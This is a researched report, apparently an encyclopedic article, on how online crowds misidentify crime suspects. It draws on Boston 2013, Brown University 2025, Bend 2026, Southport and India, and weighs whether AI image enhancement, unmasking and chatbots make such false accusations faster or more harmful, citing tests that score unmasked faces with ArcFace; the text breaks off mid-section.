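# Generative AI and crowdsourced misidentification of suspects

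## How online crowds name suspects, and what harm means here

Crowdsourced identification is an attempt by many people online, without official authority, to name the person behind an event. It usually follows an attack or another shocking crime whose perpetrator the public does not yet know. Participants use whatever they can find, such as news footage, police stills, and the social media profiles of people who seem to match the suspect. Some of these efforts succeed, but others end in misidentification, which means naming or showing a person who did not do the act. Axios' *Influencers play detective* reports that this happened after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 and the Brown University shooting of December 2025.

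Since 2025, people have also used generative AI to name suspects. They have it sharpen blurry images by filling in likely detail (AI enhancement) and draw the part of a face that a mask or other object hides (AI unmasking), and they ask chatbots about names. The tools are almost free and their output looks plausible. Whether they speed up or worsen the harm to innocent people depends on which step of a false accusation they affect and how one measures the harm.

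### Tip lines, investigators and smears

A tip line also draws on the public, but callers report privately to an office that can check the information, so nobody outside the police has to learn whom they suspect. The Dutch police run an app, Burgernet, that messages people near an incident, collects their replies and notifies them when the case is over. Dekker and Meijer's *Citizens as Aides or Adversaries?* analyzes discussions among roughly 150 European security practitioners, many of them police officers, at six workshops in 2017 and 2018. The practitioners welcomed tips and help from people protecting their own neighborhoods. They objected to public accusations, and some objected even when the accusation proved correct, because exposure can harm both the suspect and the prosecution. Only anonymous summaries of the discussions survive, so we don't know how many participants held each view.

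Digital vigilantism combines crowdsourced identification with exposure, harassment or punishment of the person named. Its usual method is doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address or phone number, without consent. The people doing the identifying can be doxxed too. A volunteer in The Hague who helped identify people from the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol told Yousef (2022), in *Amateur sleuths help to identify hundreds of suspected Jan. 6 rioters*, that someone had published pictures of where she lives.

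Open-source investigation uses much the same material as an online crowd but follows stricter procedures. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a United Nations guide for human rights investigators, defines it as formal and systematic online inquiry that relies at least partly on public information. For example, under the *Editorial Standards & Practices* of the investigative collective Bellingcat, researchers accuse someone only on sound evidence, normally offer that person a chance to reply, and note corrections on the article itself. They may not publish generated images, and a human employee must verify anything a generative tool adds to the research. A crowd can adopt any of these rules, but it has no editor who can refuse to publish.

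A deliberate smear differs from a mistaken accusation in what the person who starts it believes. Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird, who study rumors at the University of Washington, reserve "disinformation" for false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. In *Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they prefer the word "rumor" for most of what circulates after a crisis, because observers can use it before they know whether a claim is true or why someone is spreading it. A rumor is a claim that spreads before anyone has verified it, whether it proves true or false. The reported identity of a suspected terrorist is the standard example in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017), a survey of the research. In practice smears and rumors mix, because a liar can simply add a name to a rumor that is already spreading. *Misleading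 Ourselves* (2024), a paper on how disinformation manipulates people's joint efforts to understand a confusing event, treats rumors as a common by-product of those efforts.

### From an unknown culprit to a correction

Misidentifications tend to follow a similar sequence, though a crowd can skip steps or take several at once. It starts when many people care about an event but do not know who was responsible. Phones and security cameras have usually recorded part of the event, and someone could use a generative tool to add fake footage to the real recordings.

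Then comes a shortage of official facts, because the police either do not know who did it or will not say. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied wartime rumors in the 1940s, proposed that the amount of rumor varies with the importance of the subject times the ambiguity of the evidence:

rumor ∝ importance × ambiguity

Importance and ambiguity multiply, so an important subject produces little rumor when the evidence is clear. An unsolved attack is both important and ambiguous. Official statements reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) describes a wartime test of this that Allport and Postman published in 1947. Before President Roosevelt spoke about the losses at Pearl Harbor, 69% of a group of students believed that the losses exceeded the official figure. Five days later, after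 the speech, 46% of a comparable group still did. A generative tool could make the evidence seem less ambiguous without adding any facts, because a sharp image of a face looks conclusive.

Someone then proposes a candidate, such as a man of the right build, a colleague who behaved oddly, or a student whose web page has disappeared. An enhanced or unmasked picture could enlarge the pool of candidates, because it gives every viewer a complete face to compare with the people they know.

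A candidate becomes a suspect when people find a "match", a feature the candidate seems to share with the culprit, such as a jawline, a jacket or a way of walking. A large search can turn up many such matches by chance. If one person in 100,000 resembles the culprit closely enough to convince a casual viewer, a crowd that looks through five million profiles should expect about fifty convincing matches among innocent people, whether or not the culprit's profile is one of the five million. A generative tool could make this worse by inventing the feature that the crowd then matches.

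After the crowd finds a match, someone posts the name. A chatbot could shorten this step by suggesting a name or agreeing with one the user already has in mind.

Larger accounts then amplify the post. Zubiaga and colleagues collected 330 conversation threads, containing 4,842 tweets, about nine news stories that included several shootings, and journalists marked which rumors had proved true. Users mostly supported a rumor while it was unverified, whether or not it later proved true. News organizations' confident, well-sourced statements often turned out to be unverified too. The sample favored widely shared tweets, so it offers little evidence about rumors that died out early. At this stage, a generated face beside a real person's photograph could make an accusation easier to understand, and so easier to share, than a written argument would.

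Harm can begin within minutes of someone being named, as strangers send them threats, publish their address and write to their employer. Someone could also use a generative tool to fabricate pictures of the accused person at the scene.

A correction is a message from a user, fact-checker, platform or official saying that a rumor is false. Zubiaga and colleagues found that true rumors were resolved sooner than false ones. This is probably because an arrest can confirm a correct name at once, while an innocent person may have to wait until the police name somebody else. Generated images could prolong the wait by adding many slightly different versions of the accusation, most of which will never carry the correction.

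### A crowd that stopped short of naming

The best-documented attempt to identify suspects without publicly naming them came from the Sedition Hunters, volunteers who formed on Twitter (now X) to identify people who had attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The FBI had far more footage than it could handle, and its tip center told NPR that calls and electronic tips had risen 750%, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI Keeps Using Clues From Volunteer Sleuths* (2021).

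In *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) collected a year of English-language tweets with the group's hashtag, 321,662 in all, from 65,282 users. All but 25,324 were retweets. They used software to sort the original tweets into topics by meaning, read at least a hundred tweets for each topic they reported, and mapped who retweeted whom. About 63% of accounts in the retweet network were linked to only one other account, and fewer than 2% were linked to more than ten. The main account was retweeted by 30,429 others and retweeted nobody. A few accounts gathered the material, made the posters and set the tone, while everyone else passed the posters along.

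The volunteers gave each unidentified person a nickname as a hashtag, logged sightings in shared spreadsheets and built websites, one of which placed more than 8,000 videos on a map in time order. They checked identities using different kinds of evidence. *Sedition Hunters* (Venkatagiri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same community, describes how members combined several photographs of one person into a composite and traced clothing and equipment to particular shops, places or organizations. One volunteer worked out the time of a video from the song playing in the background. Others used face recognition, but the more careful ones treated a match only as a lead. In one case recounted in HuffPost's *The FBI's Secret Weapon In The Capitol Attack Manhunt*, a face search turned up a bodybuilder, and the volunteers confirmed the identity by finding the same clothes on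 his Instagram page.

The online groups had learned caution from their mistakes. Early on, people misidentified a man in a hat with the letters "CFD" as a retired Chicago firefighter who looked like him. In another case, members decided that someone had taped over the logo on a suspect's hat, when image-enhancement software had produced the effect. After more mistakes like these, several leading accounts began telling followers to send names to the FBI instead of posting them. Some groups preferred to give names to journalists. Yu and colleagues point out that nothing enforced the rule against posting names, and that a community centered on a handful of accounts would be a convenient target for anyone who wanted to plant false information.

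It is unclear how much online volunteers helped the January 6 investigation. By August 2021, court papers had named the Sedition Hunters in at least 13 cases, out of more than 575 federal complaints. A year after the attack, HuffPost credited online volunteers with an effect on hundreds of more than 700 cases. These figures count different things, and *Meet the internet sleuths tracking down the January 6 insurrectionists*, a CNN report carried by KION, cautioned that outsiders often could not tell whether the FBI had already identified a suspect. In one case, after the FBI raided the home of the wrong woman in Alaska, volunteers found the right one in about half an hour.

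None of this evidence gives an error rate. The two academic studies describe the community's tweets, members and methods, but neither counts how many names its members proposed or how many were wrong. The conditions were also unusually favorable, with thousands of videos, hundreds of culprits and months to work in. When a single masked gunman is on the run, there may be only one poor still image, and the public may want a name by evening. Even then, people can help without accusing anyone. In the Brown case, someone who had posted on Reddit about a suspicious man and vehicle gave investigators information that, according to the state attorney general, broke the case open.

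### Four measures of harm

People who say that AI "speeds up harm" could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Time to the first false name* is the interval between the event and the first public post that names or shows an innocent person as the culprit. Here "speeds up" means that this interval gets shorter. AI may have little room to shorten it, because crowds can produce a name within hours without AI. If the first false name appears before the police release a photograph, a tool that sharpens the photograph cannot have caused that name, whatever effect the tool has later.

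A tool could raise the *number of people falsely accused per event* without making anything happen earlier, and it could also lower it. If every user generates a different face from the same blurry still, many people come under suspicion, but if everyone shares one generated face, suspicion may fall on a single person who resembles it. Any count also needs a threshold for how widely an accusation has spread, since a name in one unread reply is hardly comparable to a name that millions have seen.

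*Reach before correction* is how many people see an accusation before a correction is attached or widely known. It depends on a race. If v(t) is the number of new viewers per hour, the accusation appears at time t₀ and the correction arrives at t₁, then

reach before correction = ∫ v(t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

A striking generated image can make an accusation spread faster without reaching more people. For example, an accusation that gains 20,000 viewers an hour for six hours reaches 120,000 people. If an image raised the rate to 30,000 an hour but also attracted fact-checkers whose correction stopped the spread after four hours, the total would be the same. Researchers rarely know the true figure because platforms count views, one person can view a post many times, and a correction under the original post doesn't appear on screenshots of it.

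*Severity* is how badly the accused person is harmed, whether by threats, loss of work, police attention or violence. It has no common unit and is only loosely related to reach. One email to an employer can get someone fired, while a post with a million views may lead only to insults. For severity, "faster" would mean that threats begin sooner after someone is named, and "worse" would mean that more cases end in serious outcomes. Most of the evidence comes from the accused, and those who have suffered most may have good reason to stay silent.

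Comparing events with and without generated images will not settle any of the four by itself, because people use these tools when the culprit is masked, the picture is bad and the search drags on. A crowd would probably accuse more innocent people under those conditions even without the tools.

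## False accusations made without generated images

In April 2013, before apps could turn a blurry face into a sharp one, the crowd looking for the Boston Marathon bombers wrongly named someone less than two and a half hours after the FBI published photographs of the suspects. Showing that AI makes misidentification faster or worse would require evidence that accusations involving AI come sooner, affect more people, spread further or do more harm than in cases like this one, where people relied on real pictures, hearsay and text.

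### Boston, April 2013

Two bombs exploded near the finish line at 2:49pm on April 15, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The FBI asked the public for photographs and videos, and users of the discussion site Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan began searching the same material. They accused people before the FBI had released images of any suspect. By April 17 they were sharing pictures of two men in matching caps, pants and boots who carried heavy dark backpacks. The captions described the men as Navy SEALs or private security contractors and the bombing as a government operation.

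Most of what researchers know about the timing comes from two studies of one collection of tweets. For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, a 2014 conference paper, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues gathered about 10.6 million tweets containing words such as "boston" or "bomb". They pulled out the 29,416 that also contained "Sunil" or "Tripathi" and sorted them into misinformation, correction and other. A year later, in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, Maddock, Starbird and colleagues sorted the same tweets into finer categories. Two people read each distinct tweet, and a third settled their disagreements. Twitter capped the collection at 50 tweets a second and the software failed several times, so the true counts are higher.

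Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student, had been missing since March 16. His family was searching for him on social media, so strangers already had his picture. Shortly after 5pm on April 18, the FBI released images of two suspects. At 7:38pm a Twitter user, apparently a former classmate, wrote that some people might think Tripathi looked like one of them, but that the photographs were too grainy to be sure. Nine minutes later someone else called him one of the bombers without qualification. Reddit users discussed the resemblance in a thread, and moderators left up a post naming him although their rules forbade naming suspects without evidence.

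For the next six hours, from 8pm to 2am, people sent only one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the bombing, and 520 of the first 725 were speculation rather than assertion. By 2am the two real suspects had shot a police officer and fought a gun battle with police in nearby Watertown, and thousands of people were listening to police radio online.

At about 2:45am on April 19, users began to tweet that the Boston police scanner had identified the suspects and that Tripathi was one of them. The scanner had never mentioned him. (The 2014 paper gives the times of these tweets as pm, which must be an error because it also places the surge between 2:40am and 3am.) During those twenty minutes, the number of false tweets sent every ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690. About a fifth of all the false tweets the researchers found were sent in the peak ten minutes.

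Posts accusing Tripathi jumped when the accusation seemed to come from the police. A new picture of him did not cause the increase. His face had already been available for seven hours, and only a small number of people had posted because of it.

The first clear denials came quickly, and by 3:20am somebody had pointed out that the suspect described on the scanner was a light-skinned white man and that Tripathi had not been named. The rumor surged again shortly before 5am, driven by a tweeted claim that he appeared in a photograph beside the eight-year-old boy who died in the blasts. Corrections nearly equaled tweets spreading the rumor at 5:21am, when users were quoting an NBC report that he was not a suspect. The FBI and news organizations named Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev at about 6:40am, and corrections outnumbered rumor tweets from 6:48am on.

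### Five false tweets to one correction

Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the accusation and 4,485 that corrected it, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The recoding a year later gave slightly different figures because it separated people who asserted the claim from those who wondered about it.

| Category | What the tweet does | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | States the accusation as fact | 19,024 |
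| Speculation | Suggests or develops the accusation | 2,620 |
| Hedge | Passes it on with some doubt | 1,222 |
| Question | Challenges it | 546 |
| Correction | Denies it | 4,110 |

The ratio of misinformation to correction is 4.6 to 1, or 4.9 to 1 if the first three categories are compared with the last two. Both figures cover the whole course of the rumor, including a long period afterward when people scolded each other for having accused an innocent man. Those reproaches count as corrections but came too late to help, so the ratio during the night must have been worse than 5 to 1.

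Even so, the rumor about Tripathi was the only one of the four Boston rumors in the 2015 study that ended with more corrections than false tweets. A false story about an eight-year-old girl killed while running the marathon, which spread quickly after someone attached a photograph, drew 44 false tweets for each correction. The story about the men with backpacks drew 18.

The most likely reason is that officials could end this rumor by naming somebody else. Once the public knew the names of both suspects, there was no unidentified suspect left for a third person to be mistaken for. Naming them could not end the backpack rumor, since its believers thought that the government had carried out the attack and would naturally blame others. That rumor came back even after the police had caught the surviving bomber.

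People argued about the accusation against Tripathi as well as forwarding it. Maddock and colleagues took random samples of 100 distinct tweets and counted the different words in each sample. Samples about Tripathi averaged 555, compared with 362 for samples about the girl who supposedly died running. Retweets made up 77% of the tweets about Tripathi and 96% of those about the girl. People who write their own messages may be more likely to look for evidence, and some of them found it.

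Another explanation is that the rumor had already lost most of its speed when the corrections overtook it. Starbird and colleagues found that false tweets declined exponentially at a steady rate after the 3am peak, with occasional small spikes. The data don't show how much of that decline the corrections caused, or how many people saw either message, because tweet counts don't measure views and the rumor also spread on Reddit and through journalists who repeated it.

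Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing he was accused of, and his body was found in the Seekonk River in Providence on April 23. Strangers left angry messages on the page his family had made to find him, and reporters phoned the family at night. Reddit apologized publicly. A count of threats against the accused would miss the harm to his family.

### Brown University, December 2025

The next case also took place at Brown University, in Providence, Rhode Island. At about 4pm on Saturday, December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people in an engineering building. The building had only two exterior cameras, and no interior camera covered the room where the gunman fired, according to the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026). Detectives pieced together his route from other cameras in the neighborhood, which showed a stocky man with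 his face covered. For five days, the public knew his build and how he walked, but not what his face looked like.

The first mix-up involved a man whom police detained and then released. After news organizations reported his name, social media users posted photographs of a different man with the same name (McCarthy, 2025, *Misinformation complicated Brown University shooting probe*, AFP).

On Monday, December 15, an anonymous user of X posted photographs and videos of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown, next to the police footage. Within hours other people were circulating his picture and email address. The first user's posts gained hundreds of thousands of views, according to *Social media users falsely blamed student days before killer was found* (Cercone, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Other users then claimed that the police had named him, or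 that his gait matched the gunman's.

The detectives had also studied the gunman's gait, using it to recognize one man in several recordings from the same afternoon and the same few streets, and they could check it against his clothes and route. The crowd used gait to pick one student out of everyone with videos online, a search wide enough to produce matches by chance. Earlier that month, according to Axios, the conservative website The Blaze had retracted a story that relied on gait analysis to accuse a former law enforcement officer of planting the January 6 pipe bombs.

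On December 16 people noticed that Brown's web pages mentioning Kharbouch were disappearing. Many large accounts treated this as the strongest evidence yet. One with nearly four million followers asked why the university had scrubbed its website of him, and Harmeet Dhillon, a senior official at the US Justice Department, amplified claims that the removal was suspicious. In Muslim Advocates' *Mustapha Kharbouch Responds to Anti-Palestinian Online Smear Campaign* (2025), Kharbouch's lawyers said that the pages came down after the accusations began, as a standard precaution for someone who has been doxxed. Brown also called it a safety measure. PolitiFact could not establish when the pages were removed, but if the lawyers are right, the accusations led Brown to remove them, and the removal then persuaded more people that the accusations were true.

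Many people who named Kharbouch avoided accusing him outright. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, compiled a dated list of posts and broadcasts, *After the Brown University shooting, right-media baselessly attacked a Palestinian student*. It includes several hosts who named or described him but added that they were not saying he was the shooter. Others on the list were blunter, and one wrote that the suspect "has been identified" as Kharbouch. After police found the real gunman, the user who posted the first pictures told Kharbouch, "I never said it was you."

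On December 16, Rhode Island's attorney general tried to counter the accusation, telling reporters that a web page could come down for many reasons and that investigators would be out looking for the person named if the name meant anything. Podcasts continued to spread the accusation on December 17. Unlike officials in Boston, who had been able to name the real suspects, Rhode Island's officials had no name to offer. Their denial therefore left the question open, and some commentators took it as part of a cover-up.

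Kharbouch described what followed as "an unimaginable nightmare" of constant death threats and hate speech, and some people demanded his deportation. His lawyers also had to answer police inquiries about where he had been on the day of the shooting, although a member of one of the agencies involved told AFP that Kharbouch had never been a person of interest. The lawyers argue that the campaign probably distracted the police from real leads, and the head of the state police complained that rumors had complicated the work. The evidence that police lost time to the rumors is weaker than these statements suggest. Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026) describes a city-commissioned review, which found that tips had inundated officials and that investigators had spent much effort on a credible lead that went nowhere. The reviewers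 attributed that effort partly to federal involvement.

### The Reddit post that found the car

On the Monday the accusation against Kharbouch began, a man posted on Providence's Reddit forum that police should look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental. He had seen another man unlock it with a key fob, back away and lock it again, and found this odd enough to go and look at the plates.

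An anonymous tipster passed the post to the police. The police report dates this to December 16, while Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* says investigators saw it on Wednesday, December 17. The post caught their attention because none of the videos they had released showed a Nissan or mentioned Florida, so the writer could not have got the detail from the news. They went back to the footage and found the car. On Wednesday they published stills of a man who had crossed paths with the suspect. That evening the man, whom the police call John, approached officers and told them he had written the post.

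Police could then search for the car, which license plate cameras had photographed at least 14 times in the city. They traced the plate to a rental office in Boston, whose records listed the name of Claudio Neves Valente, a former Brown graduate student. Officers found him dead in a New Hampshire storage facility on December 18, and officials named him late that evening.

John reported something he had seen from a few feet away, and the police could test it against facts that only they held. The people who accused Kharbouch had only compared public pictures, which the police could have done themselves. John also described a car and left investigators to work out who had rented it, so a mistake would not have exposed anyone by name.

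The forum may have mattered as well. In the Associated Press article *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*, O'Brien (2025) found few harmful accusations on the Providence forum. Its chief moderator said that the group is wary of witch hunts and that he remembers what happened to Tripathi. Other users told John to contact the FBI, and he said he did. The presence of volunteers who can remove posts and have a reason to do so is one difference between the two halves of this case that does not involve luck. This does not establish that Reddit is safer than X, since part of the Boston rumor grew on Reddit.

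### Whether AI played a part at Brown

AI images were in circulation. CBS News' *Witnesses' description of Brown University shooter matches person of interest* reports that on December 17 the police chief, Oscar Perez, urged the public not to rely on AI-generated images on social media. According to McCarthy, officials also warned that AI-enhanced versions of the images they had released could lead to more misidentifications. The police had added a little to the confusion themselves by publishing footage they called "enhanced". It is unclear from the reports what the enhancement involved.

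None of the accounts of the case connects a generated image to the accusation against Kharbouch. They describe genuine photographs and videos of him, genuine police footage, amateur discussion of his walk and build, and a missing web page. The accusation also began two days before the chief's warning. Someone may have run the footage through an AI tool without anyone else knowing before deciding that the two men looked alike, but the publicly known material is enough to explain the accusation without that.

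Grok, the chatbot built into X, apparently confused the Brown shooting with the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and failures involving AI. The error did not involve naming anyone.

The Brown case is therefore a usable baseline for how an accusation starts and spreads, but a less clean one than Boston, because generative AI tools did not exist in 2013. People were using them around the Brown rumor in 2025, though no one has shown that the tools contributed to it.

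### Bend, October 2026

Image tools had improved further by the autumn of 2026, but people still accused strangers without using them. On October 15, a 16-year-old killed three children and a teacher at Silver Rail Elementary School in Bend, Oregon, before a member of the community shot him dead. The police chief said at a press conference that the suspect was a 16-year-old from Bend but did not name him. The same day, an X user claimed that police had "confirmed the identity" of the shooter, gave a full name and asked people to spread it. Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, searched the police department's account and the news and found no such announcement. The Washington Post reported the gunman's real name on October 16, citing sources.

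The post borrowed its authority from the police, just as the scanner tweets had in Boston. It took one sentence and no picture.

On October 16 another user posted a photograph of a real person, with a name, and attributed the shooting to a transgender atheist. Lead Stories ran a reverse image search and found the same photograph on the website of a sheriff's office in Virginia, which had published it in April after an arrest in an unrelated case. The photograph was genuine but miscaptioned, with a false account of whom it showed. A generated portrait would have been no more convincing, and perhaps less, because a police mugshot already looks like a picture of a suspect.

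Some false accusations name a person chosen before the crime happens. Lead Stories has followed a running hoax in which users blame the comedian Sam Hyde for one attack after another, including the shooting at Donald Trump's Pennsylvania rally and the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, both in 2024. Others have invented variants of his name to suit attacks in Japan and Russia. Users don't have to search for a match in a hoax like this, so they can post a name immediately, and no tool could make them much faster.

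### Southport and the riots of 2024

The accusations at Brown and in Boston led to threats, and in England a false name helped bring crowds into the street. Shortly before noon on July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town near Liverpool, killing three girls and injuring ten other people. Police arrested him at the scene, so they knew from the first hour who he was. They did not publish his name, in keeping with British practice for suspects who have not been charged.

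Within about five hours, X users were sharing an Arabic-sounding name for the suspect and claiming that he was an asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. The name does not seem to have belonged to anyone. A website that presented itself as a news channel published it, which gave people an article to link to. The police said that evening that the suspect had been born in Cardiff, and said the next day that the name was wrong.

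On the evening of July 30, a crowd in Southport attacked the town's mosque, set fire to a police van and injured more than 50 officers. On August 1, a judge allowed the press to name the defendant, Axel Rudakubana, but the riots continued to spread. The worst came the following weekend, when rioters attacked hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth. The false name was therefore probably not the only cause. Many of the rioters had a grievance that did not depend on who the attacker was, and the false name prompted them to act on it.

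AI-generated pictures, including images of menacing men in Muslim dress, did appear in the agitation around the riots, but the false name itself was text. The case also shows a serious harm that the usual picture of misidentification leaves out. The name matched no real person, and the people harmed were strangers linked to the invented suspect only by a supposed religion or origin.

### Killings in India, 2017 and 2018

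The worst outcomes followed simple WhatsApp messages that warned people across India in 2017 and 2018 that gangs of child kidnappers were in their area. In May 2017, mobs in the eastern state of Jharkhand killed seven men in one day. In June 2018, a crowd in Assam killed two friends who were out on a trip, and on July 1 villagers in the Dhule district of Maharashtra beat five men to death. Over the two years, mobs acting on these rumors killed at least two dozen people.

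One of the most widely shared videos seemed to show a man on a motorcycle snatching a child from a street. It came from a child-safety campaign in Karachi, Pakistan, and somebody had cut off the ending, in which the actors return the child. Like the Virginia mugshot, the video was real but was shared with a false account of what it showed.

These are borderline cases of misidentification because the messages mostly named nobody. They described a type of person, an outsider who might approach a child, and mobs chose whom to attack. Accusations that reached more people did not lead to worse harm. The posts about Kharbouch drew hundreds of thousands of views, but no physical attack has been reported. A warning in a village group might have had only a few hundred readers, but they knew and trusted the sender, and the accused man was physically present. WhatsApp responded in 2018 by limiting how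 widely users could forward a message. Because it encrypts messages, outsiders cannot count how many people received one before a correction arrived.

### How long the true name took

The table of times leaves out the Indian rumors because there was usually no kidnapping, and so no real culprit to identify. For the other four cases, the times are measured from the attack. The first false accusation is the earliest that researchers or reporters traced, and there may have been earlier ones that nobody recorded. Because these cases became notorious, we cannot use them to estimate how often crowds accuse the wrong person or how quickly a false name typically appears.

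| Event | First false accusation | True name public | What the false accusation rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, April 15, 2013 | About 2 days (the men with backpacks); about 77 hours (Tripathi) | About 88 hours | Resemblance to real photographs, then a false report of police radio |
| Southport, July 29, 2024 | About 5 hours | 3 days | An invented name in text |
| Brown University, December 13, 2025 | 2 days (Kharbouch); the mix-up over a detained man's name probably came earlier | 5 days | Real photographs and footage, gait, a deleted web page |
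| Bend, October 15, 2026 | Same day | Next day | A false claim of police confirmation; the next day, a real photograph from another case |

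## What an AI-enhanced or unmasked face can show

The crowds in the Boston and Brown cases accused people after comparing real pictures badly. AI tools add a generated picture to the comparison, showing a sharp, complete face where the camera recorded only a blur or a mask. This face can help find a culprit only if it looks more like the culprit than like anyone else. Researchers test this by blurring or covering a known face, having a model rebuild it, and measuring how closely the result matches the original.

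### How a model sharpens or completes a face

Shrinking a gray photograph of a face from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32 reduces it from 65,536 brightness values to 1,024, each roughly the average of 64 original values. The original values can't be recovered from their averages, so a mole or a thin scar may disappear for good. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurry one, which is why Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022), in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, describe sharpening as a problem with no unique solution.

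A sharpening model picks one of those faces based on what it has learned about faces in general. Developers shrink many sharp photographs and train the model to reconstruct each original from its small version. If they score it only on its average error per pixel, it learns to blend the possible faces, and its pictures come out blurry. Many developers therefore train a second network to tell the model's pictures from real photographs, and reward the model when that network mistakes its pictures for real ones. This produces crisp eyelashes and skin texture whether or not the person had them. Diffusion models, a newer type, start from random noise and remove it in small steps, using the blurry photograph as a guide, so different starting noise produces a different face.

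Probability theory gives a compact way to describe the choice. If x is a possible sharp face and y is the blurry photograph, then

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

The term p(y | x) measures how well the face x, once blurred, agrees with the photograph. The term p(x) is the model's estimate, based on its training data, of how common such a face is. A slightly blurred photograph rules out nearly everyone except the right person, but a heavily blurred one rules out very few people, so the model draws a typical face. Velan and colleagues mention cases in which sharpening seemed to change a person's gender or age them by many years. *IQPFR* (2025), which introduces a sharpening method, acknowledges that no method preserves identity perfectly and that the changes can mislead people who try to recognize someone from the result.

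AI unmasking is harder because the photograph has no pixels from the hidden part of the face. The model fills the gap with a lower face that matches the visible eyes and forehead. Suppose two men have almost identical eyes and foreheads, but one has a heavy jaw and the other a narrow chin. Photographs of them in the same mask would look almost the same, so no model could reliably draw the right chin for both.

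The visible part of a face gives some clues to the hidden part because it hints at the person's age, sex and build. In *Identity in the spotlight*, Searston and Carragher (2026) showed people what looked like one face seen through four small circles and asked whether the piece in one circle belonged to the same person as the other three. Participants did better than chance in all but one of the conditions tested. A model could learn the same regularities, but doing better than chance is far from enough to identify one person in a city.

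### Brightening a picture and combining frames

Ordinary brightening changes every pixel by a fixed rule. It can make a face in shadow easier to see because the camera had already recorded the detail. Simple enlargement also follows a fixed rule, calculating each new pixel from its neighbors. The result is bigger but still visibly blurry.

Combining several video frames can recover detail that no single frame contains. As a person moves, the camera records the face at slightly different positions, and software can merge the frames into one more detailed picture. *Enhancing CCTV*, a 2018 study, tested a simple version of this by averaging several pixelated images of the same person. The averaged images substantially improved identification by 88 human observers, a smartphone app, and a commercial face recognition system that police use. The test of the police system used databases of 900 everyday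 photographs and 7,980 passport images.

Developers of generative tools have also begun to combine several poor images of one person. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model that does this and identified people more accurately than earlier sharpening methods. The method only works if all the images show the same person, which is easy to establish within one continuous video. If a crowd gathers stills from different cameras and mistakes two people for one, the model would blend them into a single face.

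People use "enhanced" for all of these methods, so when the Providence police called their Brown footage enhanced, the public learned little about whether the detail in it was real.

### Cooper and Farid's test of unmasking

In January 2026, social media users had AI tools remove the mask of a federal agent who had shot a woman dead in Minneapolis, and a false name followed. Cooper and Farid (2026), two researchers at Dartmouth College, then tested whether commercial tools can rebuild a hidden face well enough to identify its owner. They used three sets of photographs:

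- 400 faces of different people, with equal numbers of women and men and of Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian faces
- two photographs each of 100 people, taken in different places, light and poses
- two photographs each of 91 US senators, one in a medical mask and one official portrait

The researchers removed the lower half of each of the 400 faces and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to return the full face. Grok had no programming interface for editing images, so they entered 80 of the faces by hand on its website. They also asked ChatGPT and Gemini to draw the senators without their masks.

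To score the results they used ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system. It turns each face into a list of 512 numbers, and the face similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls toward 0 or below when they have little in common.

| What they compared | Average score | Standard deviation |
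|---|---|---|
| Two real photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Two different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Half-removed face rebuilt by ChatGPT, with the original | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Half-removed face rebuilt by Gemini, with the original | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Half-removed face rebuilt by Grok, with the original | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Masked senator unmasked by ChatGPT, with the portrait | 0.41 | 0.16 |
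| Masked senator unmasked by Gemini, with the portrait | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The test with half-removed faces was easier than a real case in one way, because it compared each rebuilt face with the photograph it came from, in the same pose and light. It was harder in another, because a real mask shows the outline of the nose and jaw. The senators' photographs avoid both problems, but the models may have seen many pictures of the senators in training, so they would probably rebuild a private person's face less accurately.

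All these scores are well below what two real photographs of one person get, but far above the score for strangers. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) therefore went too far in calling such an image about as useful as a random photo from the internet. Some of the resemblance must come from the eyes and forehead, which the tools could copy from the photograph. Cooper and Farid scored the masked photographs only after unmasking them, so we can't tell from their results whether the drawn part of the face helped or hurt the match.

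The results also varied between attempts and between tools. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, averaging 0.42. Gemini's 100 attempts ranged from 0.21 to 0.36, averaging 0.28. A face search strict enough to accept only one in a million pairs of strangers would require a score of about 0.42. About half of ChatGPT's pictures of this senator would pass, and none of Gemini's would.

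### Searching a million faces

A face search reports a match only when the score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, because fewer strangers are reported as matches, but raises the non-match rate, because more pictures of the right person are missed. Cooper and Farid chose thresholds for five false match rates and calculated how often each would miss the right senator. They repeated the calculation with AdaFace, a newer recognition system.

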